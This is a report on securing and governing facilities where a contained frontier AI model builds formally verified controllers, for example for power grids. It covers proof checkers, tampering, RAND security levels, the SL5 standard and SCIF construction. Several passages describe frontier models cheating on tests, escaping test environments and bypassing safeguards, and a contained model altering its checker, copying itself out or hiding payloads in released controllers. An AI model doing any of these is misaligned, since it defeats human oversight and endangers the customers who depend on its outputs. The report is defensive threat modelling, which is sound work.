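# Security and governance of facilities that develop high-assurance AI

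## What a high-assurance AI facility is and what it holds

A high-assurance AI facility is a guarded site where an organisation uses a powerful AI model to make narrower AI systems, and releases only the narrower ones. "High-assurance" describes the released systems, each of which comes with a proof that it is safe in a stated context of use, or with comparably strong evidence that an outsider can check. The powerful model stays inside because it has no such proof.

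This form of the idea comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to provide mathematical guarantees for AI used in places such as power grids and drug factories. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, described "a secure production facility where frontier AI capabilities remain contained" ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day). ARIA offered £18 million to one non-profit to do the machine learning work under those conditions, but cancelled the plan later that year. David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that only the control algorithms would go into service, not the frontier models that developed them (Kahn, 2025, *Can AI be used to control safety critical systems?*).

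Ordinary testing cannot supply the evidence that such products need. An evaluator asks a model a finite list of questions and counts the unsafe answers. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, argues that a clean result gives very little confidence about the questions nobody asked. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a piece of software meets its specification for every input within stated conditions. The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Ammann, May 2026) cites a US defence project in which formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by hired hackers.

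The obstacle to wider use of verification was the labour it required. Dalrymple told Kahn that it had been worthwhile only for special cases such as aircraft autopilots and nuclear plant control. AI now does much of that work. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for big-number arithmetic and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

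### From world-model to released product

People who know the application, such as grid engineers, start by writing a world-model. This is a mathematical description of the states the setting can be in and the rules by which one state leads to the next, including the effects of the AI system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that defined this family of methods, says the model should include its own uncertainty. Engineers enter a probability for an event when they know its odds and a range when they don't, and the proof has to hold across the whole range. AI assistants can help draft the model, but humans must audit it because every later step depends on it being correct.

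The same experts write the safety specification, a formula that uses the world-model's terms to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. It usually requires that if A holds now, the probability of B at a later time stays within a stated bound. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives everyday versions, such as never letting voltage drop below a set level or always keeping a set number of minutes of backup power.

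The contained model then trains a controller for the task and searches for a proof certificate, a machine-checkable argument that the controller meets the specification when operating inside the world-model. The earlier of the two calls, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), describes the contained model as a highly advanced system that is unsafe to deploy directly but usable if "securely boxed".

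A separate program, the checker, reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. Finding a proof may take enormous computing effort, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a sufficient checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code, which is short enough for people to read. Frontier models often find ways to cheat on tests, and Kahn cites the evaluation group METR's catalogue of such tricks by OpenAI's o3 model. With a deterministic checker that humans have audited, the model has no judge to persuade. When the checker rejects a proof, it can return a counterexample, which the model trains on before trying again.

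After the checker accepts a product, people at the institute, the legal organisation that runs the facility, still decide whether to release it. Once the product is in service, a monitor compares the real setting with the world-model, and a more cautious backup controller is ready to take over. The product's narrow scope also adds some safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats distilling part of a model's knowledge into verified code as a form of capability reduction, since the code contains only what the task requires.

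### A battery on a small grid

Electricity grids were ARIA's favourite example. Dalrymple (2025) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year, which better control could reduce. But grid operators will not hand control to software without guarantees. Thomas Morstyn, who leads an ARIA-funded project on AI for Britain's grid, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the lack of rigorous safeguards was "the fundamental gap for industry adoption".

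Take an invented case, much simpler than any real one. The operator of a small grid wants a battery to hold the supply frequency near 50 hertz (Hz). Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises in the opposite case. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz, w the unplanned surplus of supply in megawatts (MW), and u the power that the battery feeds in. The world-model has one rule, which applies once a second:

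next x = x + 0.01 × (w + u)

The surplus w stays between −20 and 20 MW, and the battery can deliver or absorb at most 30 MW. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 Hz if it starts there.

Suppose the contained model proposes the controller u = −60x. Substitution gives next x = 0.4x + 0.01w. Inside the band, 0.4x and 0.01w are each at most 0.2 in size, so the next deviation is at most 0.4 and the frequency stays inside the band. The same argument applies at every later second. The controller's output is never more than 60 × 0.5 = 30 MW in size, which is within the battery's power limit. This arithmetic is the certificate, and it covers infinitely many sequences of disturbances, which testing cannot do.

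In control engineering, a barrier certificate is a boundary that a system provably cannot cross from inside. The name alone doesn't mean that anyone has proved this. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which surveys such methods for power grids, includes one design whose developers checked the validity of a learned barrier only by experiment, and other work that formally verified a standard 30-node test grid.

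The battery proof depends entirely on one rule and two limits. If a 40 MW power station trips while the frequency is exactly 50 Hz, the deviation reaches −0.4 Hz after one second and −0.56 Hz after two, which is outside the band. The proof is still correct, but the grid no longer meets its conditions. In a steady shortfall of 20 MW, the battery settles at supplying 20 MW, and if it stores 10 MWh it is empty in about half an hour. The certificate doesn't cover this case because the world-model has no term for stored energy. Research models have similar gaps. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) certifies how close grid controllers come to the lowest achievable cost, on a model without line losses, voltage dynamics, protection equipment or limits on stored energy.

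Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much errors in the world-model weaken the proof's guarantee. If the world-model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the product meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year contains about 31.5 million one-second steps. Dalrymple (2025) mentions a common nuclear standard of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Meeting that standard by this formula would require an ε of about three in a trillion, and confirming that by observation would take tens of thousands of years without a fault.

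In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in sensing, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. In practice, engineers widen the limits instead, which costs more. To cover the loss of that 40 MW station, the operator needs a stronger rule, u = −80x, and a 40 MW battery in place of the 30 MW one.

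Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world-model at least writes them down where others can challenge them. This is a good reply to critics who prefer testing and think the world is too complicated for this approach, but the written assumptions may still be false. The method also suits some fields much better than others. The criteria for applications in the 2024 thesis were therefore settled science, good measurements and low sensitivity to starting conditions. A grid comes close to meeting them, unlike a system that must predict how people will behave.

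### Safe products and secure sites

*Product assurance* is evidence that the controller is safe in its context of use, and it comes from the world-model, the specification, the certificate and the checker. *Site assurance* is evidence that nobody robbed the facility or tampered with its work. It comes from locks, staff vetting, logs and inspections. A certificate is evidence about the product, not the site, though a buyer could easily take it as evidence about both.

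Product assurance depends on site assurance. Suppose an intruder opens the battery's world-model and deletes one character, so that the limit on w reads 2 MW instead of 20. The contained model can now meet the specification with a much weaker controller, u = −4x. The next value of x is 0.96x + 0.01w, which is at most 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5, so an uncompromised checker accepts the proof. On the real grid, a 20 MW shortfall pushes the frequency out of the band within three seconds. An inspector who reads the certificate finds no error, because the proof is valid for the altered world-model. An intruder could achieve the same effect by loosening the specification.

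An attacker can also replace the checker with a program that accepts everything, or leave the checker alone and swap the controller after it has passed. Ammann raises a version of this last problem, that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to trust that it pertains to the system in front of them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the underlying hardware. The intruder could even be an AI model. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee report in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. A contained model that could write to the checker's files would get its output accepted more easily by altering the checker than by finding a proof.

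Buyers can reduce their dependence on the site by running their own copy of the checker on the certificate and the exact controller they received. This catches a doctored checker or a swapped controller. To catch the zero missing from the world-model, the buyer must also compare the world-model with the grid. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, so the files that need the closest guarding may be quite short.

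Unlike tampering, copying the powerful model leaves every existing certificate as sound as before, but it gives a thief the model without the containment. According to the 2024 thesis, a method for building AI that reliably meets arbitrary specifications would also work for people with harmful specifications, so the outputs "must not proliferate irreversibly". Even a perfectly guarded site could produce something unsafe, for example by certifying a controller against a world-model that leaves out the energy in the battery.

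### What the site holds

The assets differ in whether copying or alteration does the greater harm.

| Asset | What it is | Harm from copying | Harm from alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the contained model | The thief can run the model without restrictions | Sabotaged or unreliable work, though a sound checker still rejects false proofs |
| Algorithmic insights | Ideas and methods that would let someone else build a comparable model | A rival saves years of research | Mostly lost time |
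| World-models and specifications | The assumptions and requirements behind each proof | May expose weak points in a customer's grid | Valid certificates for unsafe products |
| Checker | The small program that accepts or rejects certificates | Little or none | False proofs pass |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns, possibly including customers' records | Loss of confidential data; help to a rival | Hidden faults in the model |
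| Signing keys | Secret numbers with which the institute marks approved code and products | The thief can pass off anything as approved | The institute can no longer vouch for its products |
| Unreleased outputs | Controllers, proofs and research results that await a decision | They escape the release review | Customers may install something nobody checked |

Some of these assets, such as the checker, need protection from alteration but don't need to be secret. ARIA planned to publish its proof tools as open-source software so that anyone could verify anyone else's certificates. Algorithmic insights need secrecy instead, which is hard to maintain because staff remember them outside work. The 2024 thesis proposed strict non-disclosure agreements and rules on devices. It also said the institute would probably keep most of its inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

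Air gaps and SCIFs are common ways of protecting such things. An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside, wired or wireless, so data crosses only when someone carries it on a storage device. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that meets US intelligence standards for secret work. How much protection a site needs depends on who is likely to attack it, and the research organisation RAND grades protection in five security levels.

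### The example institute

The example institute is invented, and its figures only illustrate the general requirements. It is a UK organisation with 40 staff, one contained model and a budget of £21.6 million over two years. The budget combines the £18 million grant offered in ARIA's June 2025 call with the minimum of £3.6 million that applicants had to raise elsewhere. That comes to £10.8 million a year, or £270,000 for each member of staff, which must cover salaries, computers, the building and its guards.

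The model's weights take up one terabyte, or about 500 billion numbers at two bytes each. They would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The institute's first product is the battery controller, which contains only the number 60.

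## Choosing the threats to defend against and the level of security

On £10.8 million a year, the example institute can't defend all seven kinds of asset against every possible attacker. It has to decide what matters most and who might come after it, before anyone draws up plans for a building. The decision takes four steps:

1. Rate the harm from theft, tampering and loss separately for each asset.
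2. Name the attackers who might want to cause that harm, and estimate how much effort they would spend.
3. Choose a level of security that would probably stop them.
4. Record which attacks could still succeed, and who accepted that risk.

The ratings need to be separate because an asset, such as the checker, can be worthless to a thief but very useful to a saboteur. Loss means the institute can no longer use something, for instance after a fire or because criminals have encrypted the files for ransom. A spare copy usually solves this, but it also gives thieves a second target.

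### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual scale for the second and third steps comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level describes a system that should stop attacks in the category with the same number. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale and kept these definitions.

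| Attacker | Typical examples | People and time | Budget, up to | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
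| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 experts, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though a disgruntled employee has far less money than a gang and already has a pass to the building.

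Even SL5, the highest level, is a hopeful estimate of the protection a system provides. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in OC5.

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each category of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers can carry out the attack it prevents. The experts rated eight of the attacks as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a site that moves from SL3 to SL4 has to defend against new kinds of attack as well as better-funded versions of the old ones.

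The scores refer to a single operation, and states can try again. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a site stops nine in ten of these and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low for states, because most of their operations never become public.

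RAND's scale is also limited for a high-assurance facility because it covers only the theft of weights, not tampering or loss. An SL4 rating on this scale is no evidence that an intruder couldn't delete the zero from the battery's world-model. The institute can still use RAND's attacker categories to think about sabotage, but it has to work out for itself which defences would stop those attackers.

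The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), uses RAND's strongest attacker. This attacker has the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, years to spend on the attack, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. But the standard has a broader scope, covering tampering and loss as well as theft. Its list of assets includes research, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (from which a rival could learn to imitate it).

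The task force had in mind an AI laboratory close to automating its own research. A model that can do this is worth more for its work inside the laboratory than for what customers pay to use it, and rival states have strong reasons to steal it or hold it back. An institute that makes battery controllers is a much less obvious target, unless it holds the same model.

### Why ideas need different protection from weights

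Stealing the institute's weights over a network requires moving a terabyte, which takes about three months at one megabit per second, so the guards can look for a large, slow transfer. But a page describing a new training method crosses the same link in a few hundredths of a second.

Valuable ideas are not especially hard to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone could have explained the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of most modern language models, in a phone call or at a party. Ideas are also spread across code, slides, chat messages and people, whereas weights can be kept on a few servers.

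Anyone who can pay for the computers to run stolen model weights can use them immediately. A stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build from then on. The advantage may not last long, since others discover some innovations within a few weeks.

The RAND team held a workshop with 20 experts in 2025 and identified 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights. Six of these have no equivalent in attacks on model weights. They include coaxing a researcher into talking, recruiting a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies who work through people. They thought several attacks were feasible even for amateurs, because success depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

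The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that people learn only what their work requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 introduces formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreements, and level 4 separates them by encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Restrictions on private life also increase. Level 4 includes rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships and reviews of social media posts. Level 5 prohibits remote work on the protected ideas and includes on-site living quarters.

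These rules would be very awkward for an organisation of 40 people. The engineer who writes the battery's world-model needs to discuss it with the people who understand the proof search, and level 5 might not allow that. The level 4 ban on AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's computers would inconvenience the institute little, because it has a powerful model of its own.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow different security levels for different assets. In their example, an organisation holds its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. An organisation can't protect only its insights, however, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them.

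### What existing standards leave out

A facility can't simply follow an established standard for secure AI data centres, because there isn't one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST (SP 800-239), acknowledges this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, had already compared the most widely used general standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, which did not include AI training.

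The most basic gap is in monitoring traffic inside the cluster. An ordinary data centre inspects traffic as it enters and leaves, but in an AI cluster most of the data moves between chips inside the building, too fast for the usual inspection tools. Each server also contains a small controller that lets administrators restart and update it remotely, and an attacker who reaches the network of these controllers can spread through the whole cluster.

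FAI also found problems with the model files and the hardware. Long training runs save a checkpoint at intervals so that work can resume after a failure, and every checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. AI chips and their firmware come from few suppliers, so buyers have little bargaining power over security. Staff who suspect an intrusion may hesitate to shut down the cluster because doing so wastes expensive computing time. Few standards outside classified work require adequate protection against interception of the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

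FAI advises keeping the existing standards and adding an AI-specific layer to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The SL5 draft, which appeared the following month, is such a layer.

NIST's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, so an institute that followed it would still need a plan for those. The draft does include one threat that matters a great deal for proofs, which is faulty chips that pass the manufacturer's tests but occasionally miscalculate without warning. These errors do little harm during the search for a proof, because the checker rejects the result. An error while the checker itself is running could let a false proof through, but the institute can easily guard against that by running the checker on two different types of machine.

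Guo and Tomlinson also warn that, on shared hardware, an AI chip's memory may still hold traces of the previous customer's work. This is a reason for the institute to own its machines or rent them for its exclusive use.

### AI as an attacker

RAND's categories are based on the assumption that skill is expensive, so only a well-funded group can mount a sophisticated attack. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but had become doubtful by late 2026.

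On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to show whether a model could find its own way through a network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. The target resembles the example institute. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the target as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

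OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network only in April, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

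RAND's amateurs could easily afford $168, but the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that there was also no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards are the least reassuring for a facility, because a state that has its own model, or has stolen one, can remove them. The absence of defenders matters more, because a security team that is also on duty at night would have plenty of time in fifteen hours to notice an intruder and disconnect the network.

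Other evidence suggests some caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how well the model found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Actual attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do familiar things faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC blog post that reported such a rise since September but added that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

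The institute should judge attackers by what they can do with AI, not by how many people they employ. A criminal gang with a capable model that lacks safeguards may now be closer to OC4 than OC3. Progress in AI also limits how long a choice of level remains valid, because the models attackers use in two years will be better than the ones AISI tested.

The institute also has to worry about its own AI. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The evaluations tested hacking ability, so the models were already looking for ways into computers, but the people running the tests had not intended them to reach real systems.

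A contained model doesn't fit anywhere on RAND's scale. The insiders in OC3 have access but limited resources and expertise, while the attackers in OC4 have expertise but start outside. A frontier model inside the facility may have both access and expertise, which is why Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but it's also much better at breaking into networks. The institute has no independent way to be sure of a model's intentions, so it should base its defences on what the model is able to do.

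Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model, one with aims that its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. They argue that defences against states also address much of this danger, which is true of air gaps and strict limits on what code may run. However, version 0.1 of their standard contains no measures specific to misaligned models, and physical security and encryption cannot solve some of the problem. The contained model produces controllers that people then carry out of the site and install, so it could hide something in a controller without having to smuggle it out as a spy would. The defences against this are the checker, the human audit of the world-model and the narrow limits on what the institute releases.

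### Whether to aim for SL5

The first reason for SL5 is that nobody can take back stolen weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The institute can replace a controller if it finds a flaw, but it has no such remedy for a stolen model.

The argument is stronger because buildings, special hardware and vetted staff take years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a site can't add them at short notice, and propose preparing the slow parts early so that a laboratory can switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs to. An institute that builds an ordinary office block in 2027 may have to abandon it in 2029.

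But SL5 would be slow and expensive, and it might not work. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. The attacker's budget of $1 billion is more than thirty times the institute's entire budget. Several of RAND's experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

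The strongest objection to SL5 is that the weights may no longer be worth protecting by the time the site opens. RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding particular copies of it. The NCSC already attributes part of the rise in attacks to cheap and capable open models. If SL5 takes two years to build, and a model as good as the institute's is freely available after one, the site will open too late to protect the weights it was designed for. The objection doesn't apply if the institute replaces its model every year with a newer one that isn't public. It also doesn't apply to tampering, because a false certificate is just as dangerous when everyone has the model that produced it.

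This example uses invented figures to show when SL5 would be worth its extra cost. Suppose SL5 costs £5 million a year more than SL4, or £10 million over the two-year grant. Suppose the chance of an OC5 operation against the institute is 2% a year, and SL5 cuts the attackers' chance of success from 80% to 40%. Over two years, the extra security reduces the risk of theft by 2 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 1.6 percentage points. It is worth £10 million if a theft would do more than £625 million of harm. If a comparable model becomes public after one year, the threshold doubles to £1.25 billion.

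Most of that harm would fall on people outside the institute. An institute that counted only its own losses would never buy SL5, since it could not lose more than it has. This is a reason for the funder or the government to have a say in the security level and to pay for it.

There is also little point in keeping a model at SL5 if its developer keeps the same model at SL3, because a thief needs only one copy. The leading laboratories appear to be some way from SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already have the measures for SL1 and SL2, and describe SL3 as within reach of organisations used to sensitive work, such as defence contractors. The SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, treats SL5 as a goal to reach by 2028 or 2029. Neither assessment is an audit of a particular laboratory, so the institute should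 ask its supplier for one before it signs a contract.

### The example institute's choice

The institute can't afford to train a frontier model, so it will get one from a supplier. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The institute can download an open model, whose weights need protection from tampering but not from theft, or license a closed one. We assume that it needs a closed model and that the supplier holds its own copy at SL4.

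Harm runs from 0 to 3 in the table below. A 1 is a setback for the institute, a 2 is serious harm to the institute or a customer, and a 3 is harm that affects many people or that nobody can undo.

| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | SL4, on a site that could move to SL5 |
| Signing keys | 3 | 2 | 1 | Same protection as the weights |
| World-models and specifications | 2 | 3 | 1 | SL3 against theft; defences against tampering by OC4 |
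| Checker | 0 | 3 | 0 | No secrecy; defences against tampering by OC4 |
| Algorithmic insights | 2 | 1 | 1 | SL3 |
| Training data | 2 | 2 | 1 | SL3 |
| Unreleased outputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | SL3 until release |

The *weights* get SL4 to match the supplier's security level. A lower level would make the institute the easiest place to steal the model, and a higher one would mostly protect against thieves who could steal it from the supplier instead. Losing the weights scores only 1, because the supplier can send another copy. If the institute cannot afford SL4, it should use a less dangerous model or do the work at the supplier's site, rather than keep the same model under weaker security.

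*Signing keys* take up a few hundred bytes, so nobody can spot their theft by the amount of data taken. An attacker who stole them could send every customer a harmful controller that appears to have the institute's approval. The institute can cancel a stolen key only after it notices the theft, and it then has to reach every customer before the attacker does.

For the *world-models*, the most likely serious attacker is a state that wants to be able to cause blackouts. If the institute's only customer were one small grid, the state would probably attack that grid's control room directly. But if a hundred operators rely on the same world-model, one altered character affects all of them, and the institute becomes the better target. The institute therefore plans for OC4 from the start, requires two people to approve every change, and has customers compare the file with their own equipment. Two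 people must also approve every change to the *checker*, and customers can run their own copy of it.

*Algorithmic insights* stay at SL3. The institute's methods for finding proofs are valuable and could help someone meet harmful specifications. But the higher levels would split 40 people into groups that can't talk to each other, which would probably harm the research more than a leak would. SL3 still requires formal compartments, screening of new staff and a ban on personal devices for research work. The same rules cover training data and unreleased outputs, with extra restrictions on customers' records.

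The institute treats the contained model as both an asset to protect and a possible attacker. No SL rating fully specifies how to handle such a model, so the institute sets its own requirements: the model can't write to the checker, the world-models or the signing system, and nothing it produces leaves unless a person decides to release it.

What remains is the record of accepted risks. The institute's would include these:

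- A top-priority operation by a leading state could probably steal the weights.
- A researcher who leaves could take the main ideas to a competitor.
- A theft from the supplier would undo the institute's protection of the weights.
- The contained model might find a way out that nobody has thought of.
- A serious incident could stop all work for two weeks while staff rebuild the systems from backups.

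Each entry needs the name of the person who accepted the risk, the date, and a condition for revisiting the decision. For the first risk, this could be a new and more capable model, a decision by the supplier to move to SL5, or a warning from the NCSC that a state has taken an interest. If an equally capable model becomes public, the institute should consider whether the weights need less protection, and could spend some of that money on protecting the world-models.

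## Building the site: zones, walls, emissions and entry

The institute keeps its weights at SL4 on a site that could be upgraded to SL5, so the building needs to be close to SL5 from the start, even if the guards and procedures aren't.

The usual model for a facility that develops high-assurance AI is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The directive, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US agencies to keep one class of sensitive intelligence inside accredited SCIFs. The building instructions are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Thiergart and colleagues adapt both to AI, with models and research secrets taking the place of classified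 documents and the company's own security chief approving the building.

A British institute that holds no American secrets doesn't have to follow ICD 705, but the standard is public and very detailed. In the UK, the National Protective Security Authority advises on buildings and the NCSC on electronic emissions. Much of the detailed British guidance for secret work isn't public, so the institute could design to the American standard and ask both bodies to comment on the drawings.

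### From the fence to the inner door

The outermost defences are much like those of any large commercial data centre. *Compute at Scale* (2023) lists barbed-wire fences, vehicle controls, biometric scanners, cameras and round-the-clock guards. Concern about physical attack is growing. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61% of surveyed professionals call physical security a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024.

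These outer layers give guards more chances to notice intruders before they reach anything valuable. They can also make the inner walls cheaper. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) distinguishes closed storage, where staff lock material in approved containers when they aren't using it, from open storage, where it can stay out. A server room is in effect open storage, because staff can't lock a running rack in a container. For open storage inside the United States, a standard plasterboard wall is enough if the site has outer layers of security; otherwise, the wall needs a layer of steel mesh or plywood.

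Thiergart and colleagues distinguish Red Zones, where people and computers may handle protected information, from Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A terminal that can reach the protected network belongs in a Red Zone even if it stores nothing. Both kinds of zone can be in the same building. At the institute, reception, the finance office and the room for video calls with grid operators would be Black, and the proof researchers' offices and the server room would be Red.

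The Department of Defense advises putting the most sensitive area in the centre of a large building, on an upper floor or in the basement. People should reach it through the next most sensitive area. Fire escape routes from the less secure parts must not run through it, which is easy to arrange during design but very expensive to correct after construction.

Every entrance to a Red Zone has a vestibule, or mantrap, with two doors that can't both be open at once. Visitors must pass at least two kinds of check, such as a card and a fingerprint, while sensors detect anyone following them in. Vetting determines who may go further without an escort.

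Phones stay in metal lockers outside, at least three metres from equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones, and technicians must remove or disable the wireless parts of any machine that stays inside. This also protects against the contained model, which could otherwise use a forgotten Wi-Fi chip. The Department of Defense bans cameras inside the perimeter too, so guards can't watch the room on a screen.

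Such a room can serve visitors as well as staff. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed SCIFs for outside auditors after a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, apparently through an employee of a company that had received a copy. Inside a SCIF, an auditor can have full access to the weights without being able to take them away.

### Walls, windows and ducts

An intruder who can't get through the vestibule may try the wall. In many offices the walls stop at the suspended ceiling, so an intruder can lift a tile and climb over. A SCIF wall runs from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above, and the floor and ceiling have to be as strong as the walls. Builders finish and paint the wall's whole height, including any part above a suspended ceiling, so that a patched hole will show.

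The walls also have to contain sound. Thiergart and colleagues specify Sound Group 3 or 4. In Group 3, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. In Group 4, which the Department of Defense requires for rooms with loudspeakers or conference equipment, even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible. A standard Group 3 wall has three layers of plasterboard and a Group 4 wall has four. Small gaps can let sound through either wall, so builders seal the gap of a few millimetres that usually remains under each board.

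According to the Department of Defense, sound protection of this kind is designed to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception. A state might still listen in with a sensitive microphone on the other side of the wall. If the institute fears that a state will steal its ideas, it also needs to control the space around the Red Zone.

Windows expose a room to observation, lasers and radio waves, so the SL5 draft prohibits them. If safety rules require a window, it must be impossible to open and must block radio signals and the view. The Department of Defense allows windows that meet the perimeter's standards. Staff who spend all day in the Red Zone will probably dislike the SL5 ban, so the institute could at least put its break room in a Black Zone with daylight.

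Power, air and water lines still have to pass through the walls. Any duct with an opening larger than 619 square centimetres (about 25 by 25 cm) needs a grille or steel bars, unless one side is under 15 cm, which is too narrow for a person to get through. An inspection hatch lets staff check that the bars are still in place. Metal pipes and ducts can also carry electrical signals out of the room, so builders earth the pipes close to the wall and fit a short section of non-conducting material in each air duct.

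### Alarms and the five-minute limit

Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the interior. Under the SL5 draft, guards must respond within 5 minutes for open storage and 15 for closed storage.

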